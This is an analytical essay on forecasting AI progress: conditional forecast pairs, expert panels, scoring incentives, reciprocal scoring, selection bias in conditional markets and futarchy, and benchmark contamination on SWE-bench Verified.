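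nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that was still growing in late 2026, argues against adding the two together. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company had a single doubling, and Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale training of reasoning models later. On that reading, progress at the frontier is not much more than twice as fast as before 2024.

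Most of the evidence that would best distinguish these readings is secret. METR says that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A point on a capabilities index is also not a unit of effective compute, so even if a doubling on the index were undisputed, the pilot's imaginary panel would still have to judge what it meant in effective compute.

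### Faster falls in pretraining loss

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. It is the logarithmic penalty used to score forecasts, averaged over the tokens of a text the model has not seen.

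In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is seven times as fast. According to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

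A simple scaling law shows how this relates to effective compute. Let L be the loss, L∞ the lowest loss that any model could reach, and C the effective compute in pretraining. If

L = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

with A and α constant, then the speed at which the loss falls is

α × (L − L∞) × (growth rate of log C)

As the loss L approaches its floor L∞, the same growth in compute lowers it by less. A loss falling seven times as fast would therefore mean that log C was growing more than seven times as fast. If the fit and the scaling law are both right, growth in effective compute in OpenAI's pretraining has sped up by more than the factor of three that the pilot's milestone requires.

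This does not mean the milestone is on course. The loss record starts in 2022, so it covers only the last part of the 2018 to 2024 baseline, and the years after GPT-4 were unusually flat at OpenAI. Seven times the pace of that slow period may be less than three times the pace over the pilot's six-year baseline. The steep part of the record also covers less than a year, while the milestone needs a two-year period.

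Loss is also the measure that METR and FRI had rejected for the pilot. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they are almost three years apart. Loss alone would therefore show hardly any progress at OpenAI over a period when post-training transformed its models.

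The discrepancy has now reversed. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use long outputs, so benchmark scores can rise while loss stays flat, and that the relationship between scores and loss has changed over time. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear.

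How long the break will last depends on its cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, applying two years of ordinary human research at once. The pilot's milestone counts faster growth from any cause, so this explanation would not disqualify the break. But catching up is a one-time gain, so the pace should drop afterward, whereas it could continue or increase if AI itself is producing the improvements. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, since OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

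### Panels that assume a whole scenario

The METR pilot conditioned its forecasts on particular test results. Other surveys ask forecasters to assume a general description of how AI develops. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month, has asked them to forecast outcomes under slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. A 2026 survey of economists uses the same three-way division.

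Scenarios let economists who don't know much about AI forecast what rapid progress would do to growth or employment without judging how likely it is. The difference between their forecasts for slow and rapid progress shows how much they think AI matters. This difference gives little help with timelines, because the scenarios assume much of what a timeline forecast tries to estimate.

Broad scenarios are also hard to settle. LEAP relies on a later vote in which panelists choose the scenario "best matching" what has happened. Critics object that a forecast of this vote is not the probability that a scenario's events will occur.

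The scenario that best matches what happens may still not match it well. Suppose the rapid scenario describes AI that outperforms every software engineer, writes prize-winning novels and finds cures for cancer on its own. If AI did the first and came close on the others, most panelists might still choose "rapid" over "moderate". So there could be a 40% chance that they choose "rapid" but a much smaller chance that everything in its description comes true.

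The share of a vote also differs from the probability of an outcome. One forecaster might be sure that 30% of panelists will choose "rapid", while another thinks there is a 30% chance that all of them will and a 70% chance that none will. Both expect a 30% share on average, but the first gives a "rapid" majority no chance and the second gives it a 30% chance. Reporting both answers as a 30% chance of rapid progress would misrepresent the first forecaster's view.

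An economist who estimates growth "given rapid progress" must either imagine the scenario exactly as written or average over all the worlds in which people would call it the best match. Many of those worlds are milder than the scenario, so averaging could produce a lower estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since changed its wording. The AGI question in its LEAP survey of April and May 2026 is explicitly about whether a majority of panelists will agree that a system meets the definition of AGI. The majority threshold makes the answer a probability of a yes-or-no event. That event still depends on the panel's opinions, so if panelists take years to agree about a system that already meets the definition, the forecast dates will be later than the arrival of AGI.

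### LEAP's dates for AGI and time horizons

The AGI dates are also conditional, because panelists assumed that a majority will agree before 2100. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80%, the median expert's probability of such agreement, gives the overall probability.

| Majority agrees that AGI exists by | If it agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
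| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The experts' forecasts therefore imply a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057, later than their conditional median of 2050. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%, and a straight line between the table's dates puts that at about 2057. This is only approximate because it treats the medians as one person's views. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of eventual agreement, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

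LEAP's experts seem to expect much slower progress than the METR pilot's experts. The pilot's experts gave a 20% chance to a threefold acceleration before 2029, which they generally took to imply AGI. LEAP's experts reach 20% for AGI only in 2039. The questions differ, and waiting for a vote may explain some of the delay, but the ten-year gap is far larger than any effect the pilot's condition about month-long projects had on its experts' forecasts. The choice of panelists can therefore affect a forecast more than the condition does.

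LEAP also asked experts to rate AI's overall impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Each expert spread probabilities over the levels. On average, they gave 35% to level 8 (a technology of the century, such as electricity), 24% to level 9 (comparable to agriculture), and 11% to level 10 (comparable to the rise of humans). However, two people could still disagree in 2040 about whether AI had mattered as much as electricity.

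Questions about METR's time horizon are much easier to settle, because METR publishes the number. LEAP used the 80% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that AI completes with 80% success. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters.

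On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months. If the 80% horizon kept to that pace, it would rise from Mythos's result to eight hours in about five and a half months, by the autumn of 2026. The median expert had expected it to reach that level in 2030.

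## Why few conditional forecasts are ever scored

Most conditional forecasts about AI are never scored, whereas anyone can check LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon against a published number. When the indicator resolves, one forecast in each conditional pair can no longer be scored because its condition was not met. The other can't be scored until the milestone resolves, which may be decades away. Few people forecast on these pairs at all.

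These obstacles have different effects. Annulment removes a forecast permanently, as happened to the July 2028 date in the pair on US compute restrictions. A distant milestone only delays the score. Christiano's 40% for transformative AI still applied after an AI won gold in July 2025, but nobody can count the milestone as missed until 2040 has ended. A small crowd makes the median less reliable but doesn't change the number of outcomes. The compute pair had 12 forecasters, and adding more would not have prevented the annulment.

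Delay affects ordinary forecasts too. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, which draws on Metaculus and PredictionBook, notes that few public forecasts made more than about a year ahead have been scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk asked 172 questions, and only 38 had known outcomes about three years later, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Conditional questions with the same dates would have produced even fewer. Prediction markets have also been slow to try conditional questions because refunds are a nuisance and sports gambling attracts more customers, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

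### What a careful forecast earns

Honest reporting gives the best expected score even on a branch that Metaculus will probably annul. But working out an honest answer takes effort, and the reward for that effort shrinks in proportion to the chance that the condition holds. If a forecaster's considered view is p and a hasty answer would be q, careful thought lowers the expected Brier penalty by

P(X) × (p − q)²

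The same factor appears in a market. Suppose a trader who believes p buys conditional contracts at price c. If the condition holds, each dollar returns p/c on average, and if it fails, the dollar comes back. The expected profit per dollar is

P(X) × (p/c − 1)

The table applies these formulas to a forecaster who corrects a 20-point error and to a trader who spends $100 on contracts that cost 40 cents each but that the trader values at 50 cents.

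| Chance that the condition holds | Brier penalty saved | Expected profit on $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04 | $25 |
| 50% | 0.02 | $12.50 |
| 15% | 0.006 | $3.75 |
| 8% | 0.0032 | $2 |

The profits don't account for the interest a trader gives up while waiting. In a savings account at 4% interest, $100 earns $4 in a year. If the condition has an 8% chance of being met and settles within a year, the trader would earn more on average by leaving the money in the bank, even though the market price is off by ten points. The condition must have more than a 16% chance for the bet to pay more than the account. If the refund takes four years to arrive, that threshold rises to about 68%.

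Metaculus forecasters risk time instead of money, but they can still use the formula to decide which branch to spend it on. With Christiano's 8% probability of a gold medal, an error on the gold branch has to be 3.4 times as large as an error on the other branch to lower the expected score by the same amount.

Weak incentives also make a market's price cheap to move. *How I learned to stop trusting prediction markets and love* describes a Manifold market on whether Kamala Harris would win the 2024 election with each possible running mate. One trader spent 140 units of play money, worth at most 20 cents, to raise her estimated chance with Gretchen Whitmer from 38% to 44%, matching her overall chance. Manifold would refund all but about three units once Harris chose someone else. Manifold's politics newsletter then cited the new figure as evidence that Whitmer was a viable choice. The newsletter's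 writer conceded the point but argued that conditional markets can still be useful when the condition has more than a 25% chance of being met.

Dividing the prices of two ordinary markets avoids refunds, but small price errors can distort the result when the condition is unlikely. With Christiano's numbers, a gold medal would be priced at 8% and gold together with transformative AI at 3.2%, which implies a 40% chance of transformative AI given gold. An error of one point in each price could move that anywhere from 24% to 60%. A commenter on the Manifold post saw this in 2016 on Betfair, a busy real-money exchange. For candidates with less than about a 10% chance of nomination, the implied chances of winning the presidency if nominated were scattered between 0 and 100%.

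Another commenter replied that Metaculus forecasters usually report their true beliefs even when they aren't rewarded for it, and that problems arise mainly on questions with fewer than about ten forecasters. Several of the AI pairs have barely more than that.

Scoring can also discourage people from answering a question. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) showed that someone with an average Brier penalty of 0.16 protects that average by skipping every question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know the probability exactly, because a correct forecast of 40%, for example, has an expected penalty of 0.24. Systems that reward volume have the opposite problem, because a forecaster can climb the rankings by copying the community median on every question.

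An organizer could restore the incentive by dividing each reward by the probability of the condition, so a score on a branch with an 8% chance would be multiplied by 12.5. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) develops a rule of this kind for markets that guide a choice between actions. Under that rule, forecasters expect the same payoff as if each action had its own market that always paid out. The decision maker must choose partly at random, so that every action has some chance of being chosen. Without that randomness, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out, no strictly proper rule can score forecasts about the actions not taken. Governments will not meet this requirement by restricting compute at random. Larger rewards also do not make a condition more likely to occur.

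### How many pairs a test would take

Suppose forecasters give many different milestones a 20% chance if their indicators occur, and the true rate is 40%. A standard calculation gives the number of scored forecasts needed to expose the error. It allows a 5% risk of rejecting a correct forecast and asks for an 80% chance of catching a wrong one:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.842 × √(0.4 × 0.6)) / (0.4 − 0.2)]² ≈ 29

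The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% false-rejection rate and 80% power. A checker would reject the 20% forecast if at least ten of the 29 milestones happened. That would occur about 5% of the time if 20% were right and 79% of the time if the true probability were 40%.

If each condition has a 15% chance of holding, 29 scored forecasts require about 190 pairs. At the Conditional Cup's pace of one new pair a week, writing them would take more than three and a half years, plus the wait for the milestones. The Cup's planned 60 pairs would yield nine scored forecasts, and the chance of catching the error would fall to about 27%.

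The branch where the indicator doesn't occur supplies far more scores, about 160 from the same 190 pairs. But when an indicator is unlikely, the forecast without it is very close to the unconditional one, so these scores provide little evidence about the indicator. It would take about 6,800 of them to distinguish Christiano's 23.7% from 25%.

The calculation also assumes that the outcomes are independent, but AI milestones tend to arrive early or late together. In FRI's tournament, progress on three AI benchmarks and at the mathematical olympiad was faster than expected. Superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures. More plausibly, a single mistake about the general pace of AI affected all four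 of their forecasts.

When the average correlation between outcomes is r, n scored forecasts are worth roughly

n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent ones. A correlation of only 0.02 raises the requirement from 29 scored forecasts to 68, or about 450 pairs. At 0.1 the formula never exceeds 10, so no number of pairs would be enough. Further evidence would have to come from periods in which AI moved at a different pace.

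### Early scores come from fast worlds

An indicator or milestone can resolve yes on any day before its deadline, but it can resolve no only at the deadline. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, Christiano's 40% forecast can be scored ten years early, but if it never arrives, the forecast stays open until the end of 2040. Anyone who collects results before the deadlines will therefore find only milestones that happened.

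A collection that includes only indicators that occurred early remains biased even after the milestones resolve. Imagine 100 futures with fast AI progress and 100 with slow progress. Suppose the indicator occurs by the end of 2027 in 60 of the fast futures and 10 of the slow ones, and by its 2030 deadline in 80 of the fast futures and 40 of the slow ones. The milestone follows in 60% of the fast futures where the indicator occurs and 10% of the slow ones. An accurate forecast conditional on the indicator occurring by its deadline is 43%, because the milestone happens in 52 of those 120 futures. Among the 70 futures where the indicator came early, the rate is 53%, so the accurate forecast would look too low if it were scored only on those.

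Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. At every checkpoint before the last deadline, that forecaster's probabilities appeared too low. Lehmann then took all 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had resolved on Metaculus as of August 2024, with about 435,000 forecasts. Only 35 had deadlines still to come, such as one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Among forecasts of the same probability, including those 35 questions raised the frequency of "yes" by 1.47 percentage points.

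Counting a question only after its deadline, even if the answer came years earlier, removes the bias. According to Lehmann, Metaculus adjusts for this bias in its public track record. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar rule for tests on past questions, which is to keep only those for which every possible answer could already be known. It reports that at least 3.8% of the questions in one existing dataset and at least 10% in another broke this rule. Under the deadline rule, a conditional pair can't be counted until both deadlines have passed, which makes the shortage of scores worse. Lehmann's preferred solution is to collect a probability for each year, so that people can check the part of the forecast that has already come due. Metaculus already collects forecasts in this form for conditional pairs whose child question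 has a date as its answer.

The olympiad result in FRI's tournament is an example of the bias. That question asked in which year an AI would win gold, so it had an answer by 2025 only because the win came early. The benchmark questions asked for scores, which would be known whether high or low. Without the olympiad question, the superforecasters' average rises from 9.7% to 12.2% and the experts' from 24.6% to 30%. Both groups still underestimated AI, so early resolution explains only a small part of their error. By contrast, *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found that forecasters on Metaculus and PredictionBook tended to overestimate the chance of "yes".

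### The missing calibration record

Neither Metaculus nor Manifold seems to have published a calibration record for conditional questions, and no outside researcher seems to have measured their calibration. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* covers Manifold's resolved yes-or-no markets but excludes those that resolved "N/A", which include every conditional market whose condition wasn't met. It doesn't separate the remaining conditional markets from other markets.

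The closest measured test comes from social science. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 researchers trade on whether 41 published experiments would succeed if repeated. The organizers had promised to repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the remaining 17. They also divided payoffs by each study's chance of selection, since traders would otherwise have had reason to ignore studies that seemed unlikely to be chosen.

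Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the 12 with the lowest. So a conditional market can separate strong candidates from weak ones when its organizers fix the incentives. Only two studies in the middle of the price range had outcomes, so the test provides little evidence about calibration there. The organizers could also make the conditions come true, which nobody can do for most AI indicators.

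### Nearer milestones and shorter steps

The simplest remedy is to choose more likely conditions and earlier milestones. If conditions hold half the time, getting 29 scored forecasts takes 58 pairs instead of 190. Forecasts about a 2028 milestone are also scored while the people who made them are still interested.

A good record on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run catastrophic risks, so readers could not use it to judge which side of the debate to trust. FRI plans to repeat the comparison when more questions resolve in 2030. A record on short-term AI milestones might be a better guide to the date of AGI, but that remains untested.

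Another remedy is to break a long forecast into a chain of indicators, each a few years after the last. Each step resolves sooner, but a forecast is annulled if any indicator it depends on fails to occur, so forecasts later in the chain are less likely to be scored. Suppose three indicators precede the milestone, and each has a 50% chance if the earlier ones occurred. A forecast of the second indicator given the first would be scored half the time, and a forecast of the milestone given all three would be scored an eighth of the time. Forecasters could avoid this by waiting to see how each step turned out before forecasting the next, but then they would no longer be stating in advance what an indicator would mean.

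Forecasts can also be chained, with each one predicting the next. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers a market on whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100. Traders today would bet on the market's price in five years, traders then would bet on its price five years later, and only the last group would bet on the economies themselves. In an ordinary market, an analyst who knows that the right price is 52% rather than 50% would earn only 4% over five years. The analyst could earn much more from the same knowledge by betting on which narrow range the next price will fall in.

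For AI, forecasters could predict what probability the community will give to AGI by 2040 once an indicator has resolved. These forecasts could be scored within a few years, and scoring them is close to checking whether people revise their views as they said they would. But in a chain of such forecasts, every one except the last is scored against a later opinion rather than the outcome, so an error that forecasters keep making would not lower their scores until the end.

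### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring does not use the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median. Forecasters can then be rewarded for both branches of a conditional pair as soon as the teams finish, whether or not the condition ever holds.

The method relies on each team expecting the other to look for the truth. Suppose three people win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths in the next century. They could all say zero without doing any research. But if everyone knows that one of them will research the question properly, the other two can match that answer only by researching it too.

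In the main experiment, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities less than four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group entered a random draw. On a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy prizes (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03) but better than the control group.

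This shows that people work about as hard and perform about as well when a good panel's judgment is used in place of the true answer. It doesn't test what happens when the panel is wrong. The questions were short-range, and participants had links to historical data for each.

A second study used the method on questions whose answers could not be known. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies or bundles of policies would prevent. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their forecasts of total deaths, which could be checked, were far too low. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but the count had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September.

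The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement. *Mantic Monday 11/15* notes that good forecasters who expect weak answers from the other team will give weak answers too, and that nobody gains from knowledge the other team lacks. For example, a forecaster in 2022 might have believed that an AI had a 40% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025 but expected the other team to say 2.3%, the superforecasters' actual figure. Under ordinary Brier scoring, reporting 2.3% instead of 40% would add (0.4 − 0.023)², or 0.142, to the forecaster's expected penalty. Under reciprocal scoring with squared error, the forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.142 for reporting 40% and none for reporting 2.3%.

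Karger and colleagues reply that little knowledge stays private in a large team. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This argument applies to an obscure article, but not to a way of thinking about AI that few superforecasters shared. In a survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, though by only about 15% on average.

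Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to weaken the pull toward consensus. Forecasters report one after another, the market stops at a random point, and it pays most of them based on the final forecast. The last forecaster has seen more information than the earlier ones, so that forecast is a better substitute for the truth than a parallel team's median. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classes this as a way of scoring people against their peers. It is skeptical of settling an ordinary market at its own last price, arguing that such a market is a bubble because nothing outside it gives the contracts a value.

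## How selection shapes a conditional probability

A conditional probability reflects every difference between futures in which the indicator occurs and futures in which it doesn't, so even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast does not measure the indicator's own effect. Christiano's 40% for transformative AI given a medal, for instance, also reflects the good progress that usually comes with a medal.

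Forecasters normally want this from a signpost. Someone watching for fast progress wants to know what a medal is evidence of, whether or not the medal itself speeds anything up. But the forecast misleads anyone who reads it as the effect of making the indicator happen. A legislator deciding whether to restrict AI companies' computing power needs to know what the restrictions would change. Statisticians write P(Y|X) for the probability of Y after someone observes X, and P(Y|do(X)) for its probability after someone makes X happen.

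### A restriction that seems to speed AI up

An invented example shows how far apart these probabilities can be. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Governments restrict compute in 40% of fast futures, where AI alarms more people, and in 10% of slow ones. Without restrictions, the chance of reaching the milestone is 70% in fast futures and 20% in slow ones. Restrictions lower each chance by ten percentage points. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such futures.

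| | Futures | Milestone happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, restricted | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Fast, unrestricted | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| Slow, restricted | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Slow, unrestricted | 450 | 90 | 20% |
| All restricted | 250 | 125 | 50% |
| All unrestricted | 750 | 300 | 40% |

The conditional forecasts are 50% with restrictions and 40% without, although restrictions make the milestone less likely at either speed. The forecast is still higher with restrictions because 80% of the restricted futures are fast, compared with 40% of the unrestricted ones. If governments had left the 250 restricted futures alone, the milestone would have had a 60% chance in them. Selection therefore raises the forecast with restrictions by 20 points relative to the one without, and the restrictions lower it by 10.

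If governments decided by tossing a coin, AI progress would be fast in half of the futures with restrictions. The forecasts would then be 35% with restrictions and 45% without, which are the numbers the legislator needs. When governments don't decide at random, someone who hears only that restrictions have passed should still raise their forecast from the unconditional 42.5% to 50%. But if governments acted because of an electricity shortage unrelated to the speed of AI progress, the right forecast would be 35%. One remedy is to include the reason for the restrictions in the condition. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to the company's forecasting software, does this for a US ban on an AI model, with separate forecasts for a mistaken ban and for one prompted by a real risk of foreign access.

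In the Metaculus pair of questions on compute restrictions, forecasters expected the milestone 15 months later with restrictions than without. If they also thought restrictions were more likely in worlds where AI progresses quickly, they must have believed that restrictions would delay the milestone by more than 15 months.

Forecasters could also estimate both branches separately for fast and slow progress, which would reveal the ten-point cut in each. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight describes this method for markets in *Prediction market does not imply causation* but advises against it. Dynomight points out that it requires controlling for everything that influences both the condition and the outcome, and for nothing that the condition influences. Controlling for the number of AI chips in use, for instance, would hide part of the effect of compute restrictions.

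Adjusting for an imperfect measure of speed can also give the wrong answer. Suppose forecasters can't observe speed directly and instead use a benchmark that AI passes in 80% of fast futures and 20% of slow ones, whether or not governments restrict compute. Among futures where AI passes, the chance of reaching the milestone is 57.1% with restrictions and 56.4% without. Among those where it fails, the chance is 35% with restrictions and 27.1% without. Restrictions still seem to make the milestone more likely in both groups, even though the benchmark is a fairly good guide to speed.

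### The argument over conditional markets

This problem matters most when people use conditional forecasts to make decisions, as Robin Hanson has proposed since 1999. A board could open one market on the company's share price if it fires the chief executive and another if it does not, then choose the option with the higher price. Hanson calls government by this method futarchy.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) raised the objection with an invented market on whether electing Hillary Clinton would change the risk of a nuclear attack. In 2022, Dynomight applied it to an actual market, which used play money. Traders put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and their prices implied 5.4% if it did not. Dynomight thought the most likely explanation was that NATO and Russian planes might clash. But a declaration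 would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had realized, and leaders like that might take other risks, such as sending in tanks.

Putting the decision well before the outcome removes only part of the problem. A board that fires its chief executive next month cannot be reacting to a share price two years from now, but it could be acting for a reason that also affects that price. Alexander's example is a bad economy that leads voters to elect Democrats in 2026 and then continues into 2027. The Democrats' victory would predict the bad economy of 2027 without having caused it.

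Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that promising to follow the market, as a way to avoid hidden reasons, also fails. The example uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. After a week of trading, the organizer flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin.

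Coin A is the better choice for anyone who has to choose now. But a trader should pay more for coin B, because other traders may discover which kind it is before the market closes. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. If it always lands heads, the contract will pay. If traders were certain to find out which kind it is and act on it, a contract on coin B would be worth a dollar. If they still chose the wrong coin 5% of the time, it would be worth about 96 cents.

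Bolton Bailey tried this with a real market and promised to reveal coin B's type 24 hours before the close. Traders bid coin B far above coin A, as Dynomight had predicted. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the price was badly biased but says this happened because traders set it before new information arrived, and the decision was made after. By the close, everyone knew coin B's type and the prices were right.

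Hanson proposes that organizers announce the decision time shortly beforehand and let people with inside knowledge trade, so that prices reflect the information used in the decision. If nobody knows when the decision will come, organizers can hold a market before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* adds that causal and conditional estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices do not contain. In one of its examples, selection makes keeping a chief executive look better than firing one, although firing is the better choice. Hanson designed that example as a worst case and found such reversals rare in the other patterns he examined.

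In the comments on Dynomight's essay, another reader partly defends the markets. The reader argues that traders have no reason to overpay if their own bid would cause the organizer to flip a coin, because they then can't rely on a refund. On this view, the highest price may still identify the best option, even if the prices of unlikely options are wrong. Dynomight disagrees and asks what assumptions would make prices settle at the causal probabilities.

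AI policy forecasts have the gap that Hanson wants to close. Between 2023 and 2026, legislators considering compute restrictions could learn a lot about AI progress that forecasters didn't know in 2023. Nobody ties such a law to a forecast, its date is uncertain, and officials who get secret briefings are unlikely to trade on what they learn. Even if Hanson is right about well-run futarchy, Dynomight's warning still applies to a Metaculus pair about regulation. The partial defense doesn't help much either, because anyone using a signpost needs the right probability, not just the right ranking.

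### Deciding partly at random

Forecasters may also have a reason to lie about an option to influence the decision. Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager choosing between two developers in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the true chances are 70% and 80%. The expert can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A, and only if the manager hires A. So the expert gains by pushing B's forecast below 70%, although B is the better choice.

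Dividing each score by the probability of its condition, the remedy for weak incentives, also removes this reason to lie. If the manager takes action a with probability d(a), the expected payment is

Σ d(a) × [score(a) / d(a)] = Σ score(a)

The probabilities cancel, so the expert no longer cares which developer gets the job. To prove that the choice must be partly random, Chen and colleagues consider an action that the manager will certainly not take, such as hiring A. Someone who gives A a 20% chance of finishing on time and someone who gives A a 70% chance would then expect the same payment as each other from any given report, so no scoring rule can make honesty the single best choice for both.

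Choosing at random also removes the selection in the restriction example, because a coin toss carries no information about whether progress is fast. But the organizer must then sometimes take an action that looks worse, and the worst possible loss grows without limit as the chance of choosing any one action approaches zero.

Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 19 of the numbers, everyone gets a refund and the decision maker chooses freely. On the last, the bets stand and a coin toss makes the decision. The bets on each branch therefore have only a 1 in 40 chance of counting. A mispriced contract that would earn a trader $25 on $100 if the condition were certain would earn about 63 cents on average.

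Hanson's less demanding proposal is to cancel at random about 5% of the changes a market has approved. A reader objects that the bets would have to be conditional on the random cancellation, and the restriction example supports this objection. If governments cancelled 5% of their planned restrictions at random, the forecast without restrictions would rise only from 40% to 40.3%, because the cancelled cases would make up less than 2% of that branch. A forecast for the cancelled cases alone would be 60%. Comparing it with the 50% forecast for restrictions that went ahead correctly shows that restrictions lower the probability by ten points.

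Nobody can set most AI indicators at random. A benchmark score depends on what AI can do, so a decision maker can't settle it with a coin toss, and disasters can't be randomized either. A company could assign AI tools at random to some of its research teams and measure how much faster they work, but it could not randomize whether AI has become able to do their jobs.

Close votes are the nearest substitute for random assignment. Hanson has suggested election markets that count only if the result is almost a tie, since chance then largely decides the winner. A question about compute restrictions could apply only if a bill passes or fails by one or two votes. The two branches would then be much more alike, though a narrow vote might itself have consequences, such as a quick attempt to repeal the law. Most such questions would be annulled because few votes are that close.

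### When developers train for the test

Selection becomes a problem for a signpost when the indicator occurs for a reason that has little to do with the milestone. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimize for. Forecasting questions, like benchmarks, favor precise tasks because those are easy to score.

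Suppose AI has a 50% chance of acquiring a research skill by 2028, and an AI with the skill passes a test 90% of the time. If an AI without the skill passes 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability of the skill to 90%. If developers train for the test, so that an AI without the skill passes half the time, a pass raises the probability only to 64%.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, is an example of this. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could each reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks, so they had evidently seen those tasks in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the problems'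 tests rejected correct solutions.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. A question about whether AI would reach 90% would therefore have been a poor signpost, because a model that had memorized the answers could reach that score more easily. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case with the help of memorized release notes.

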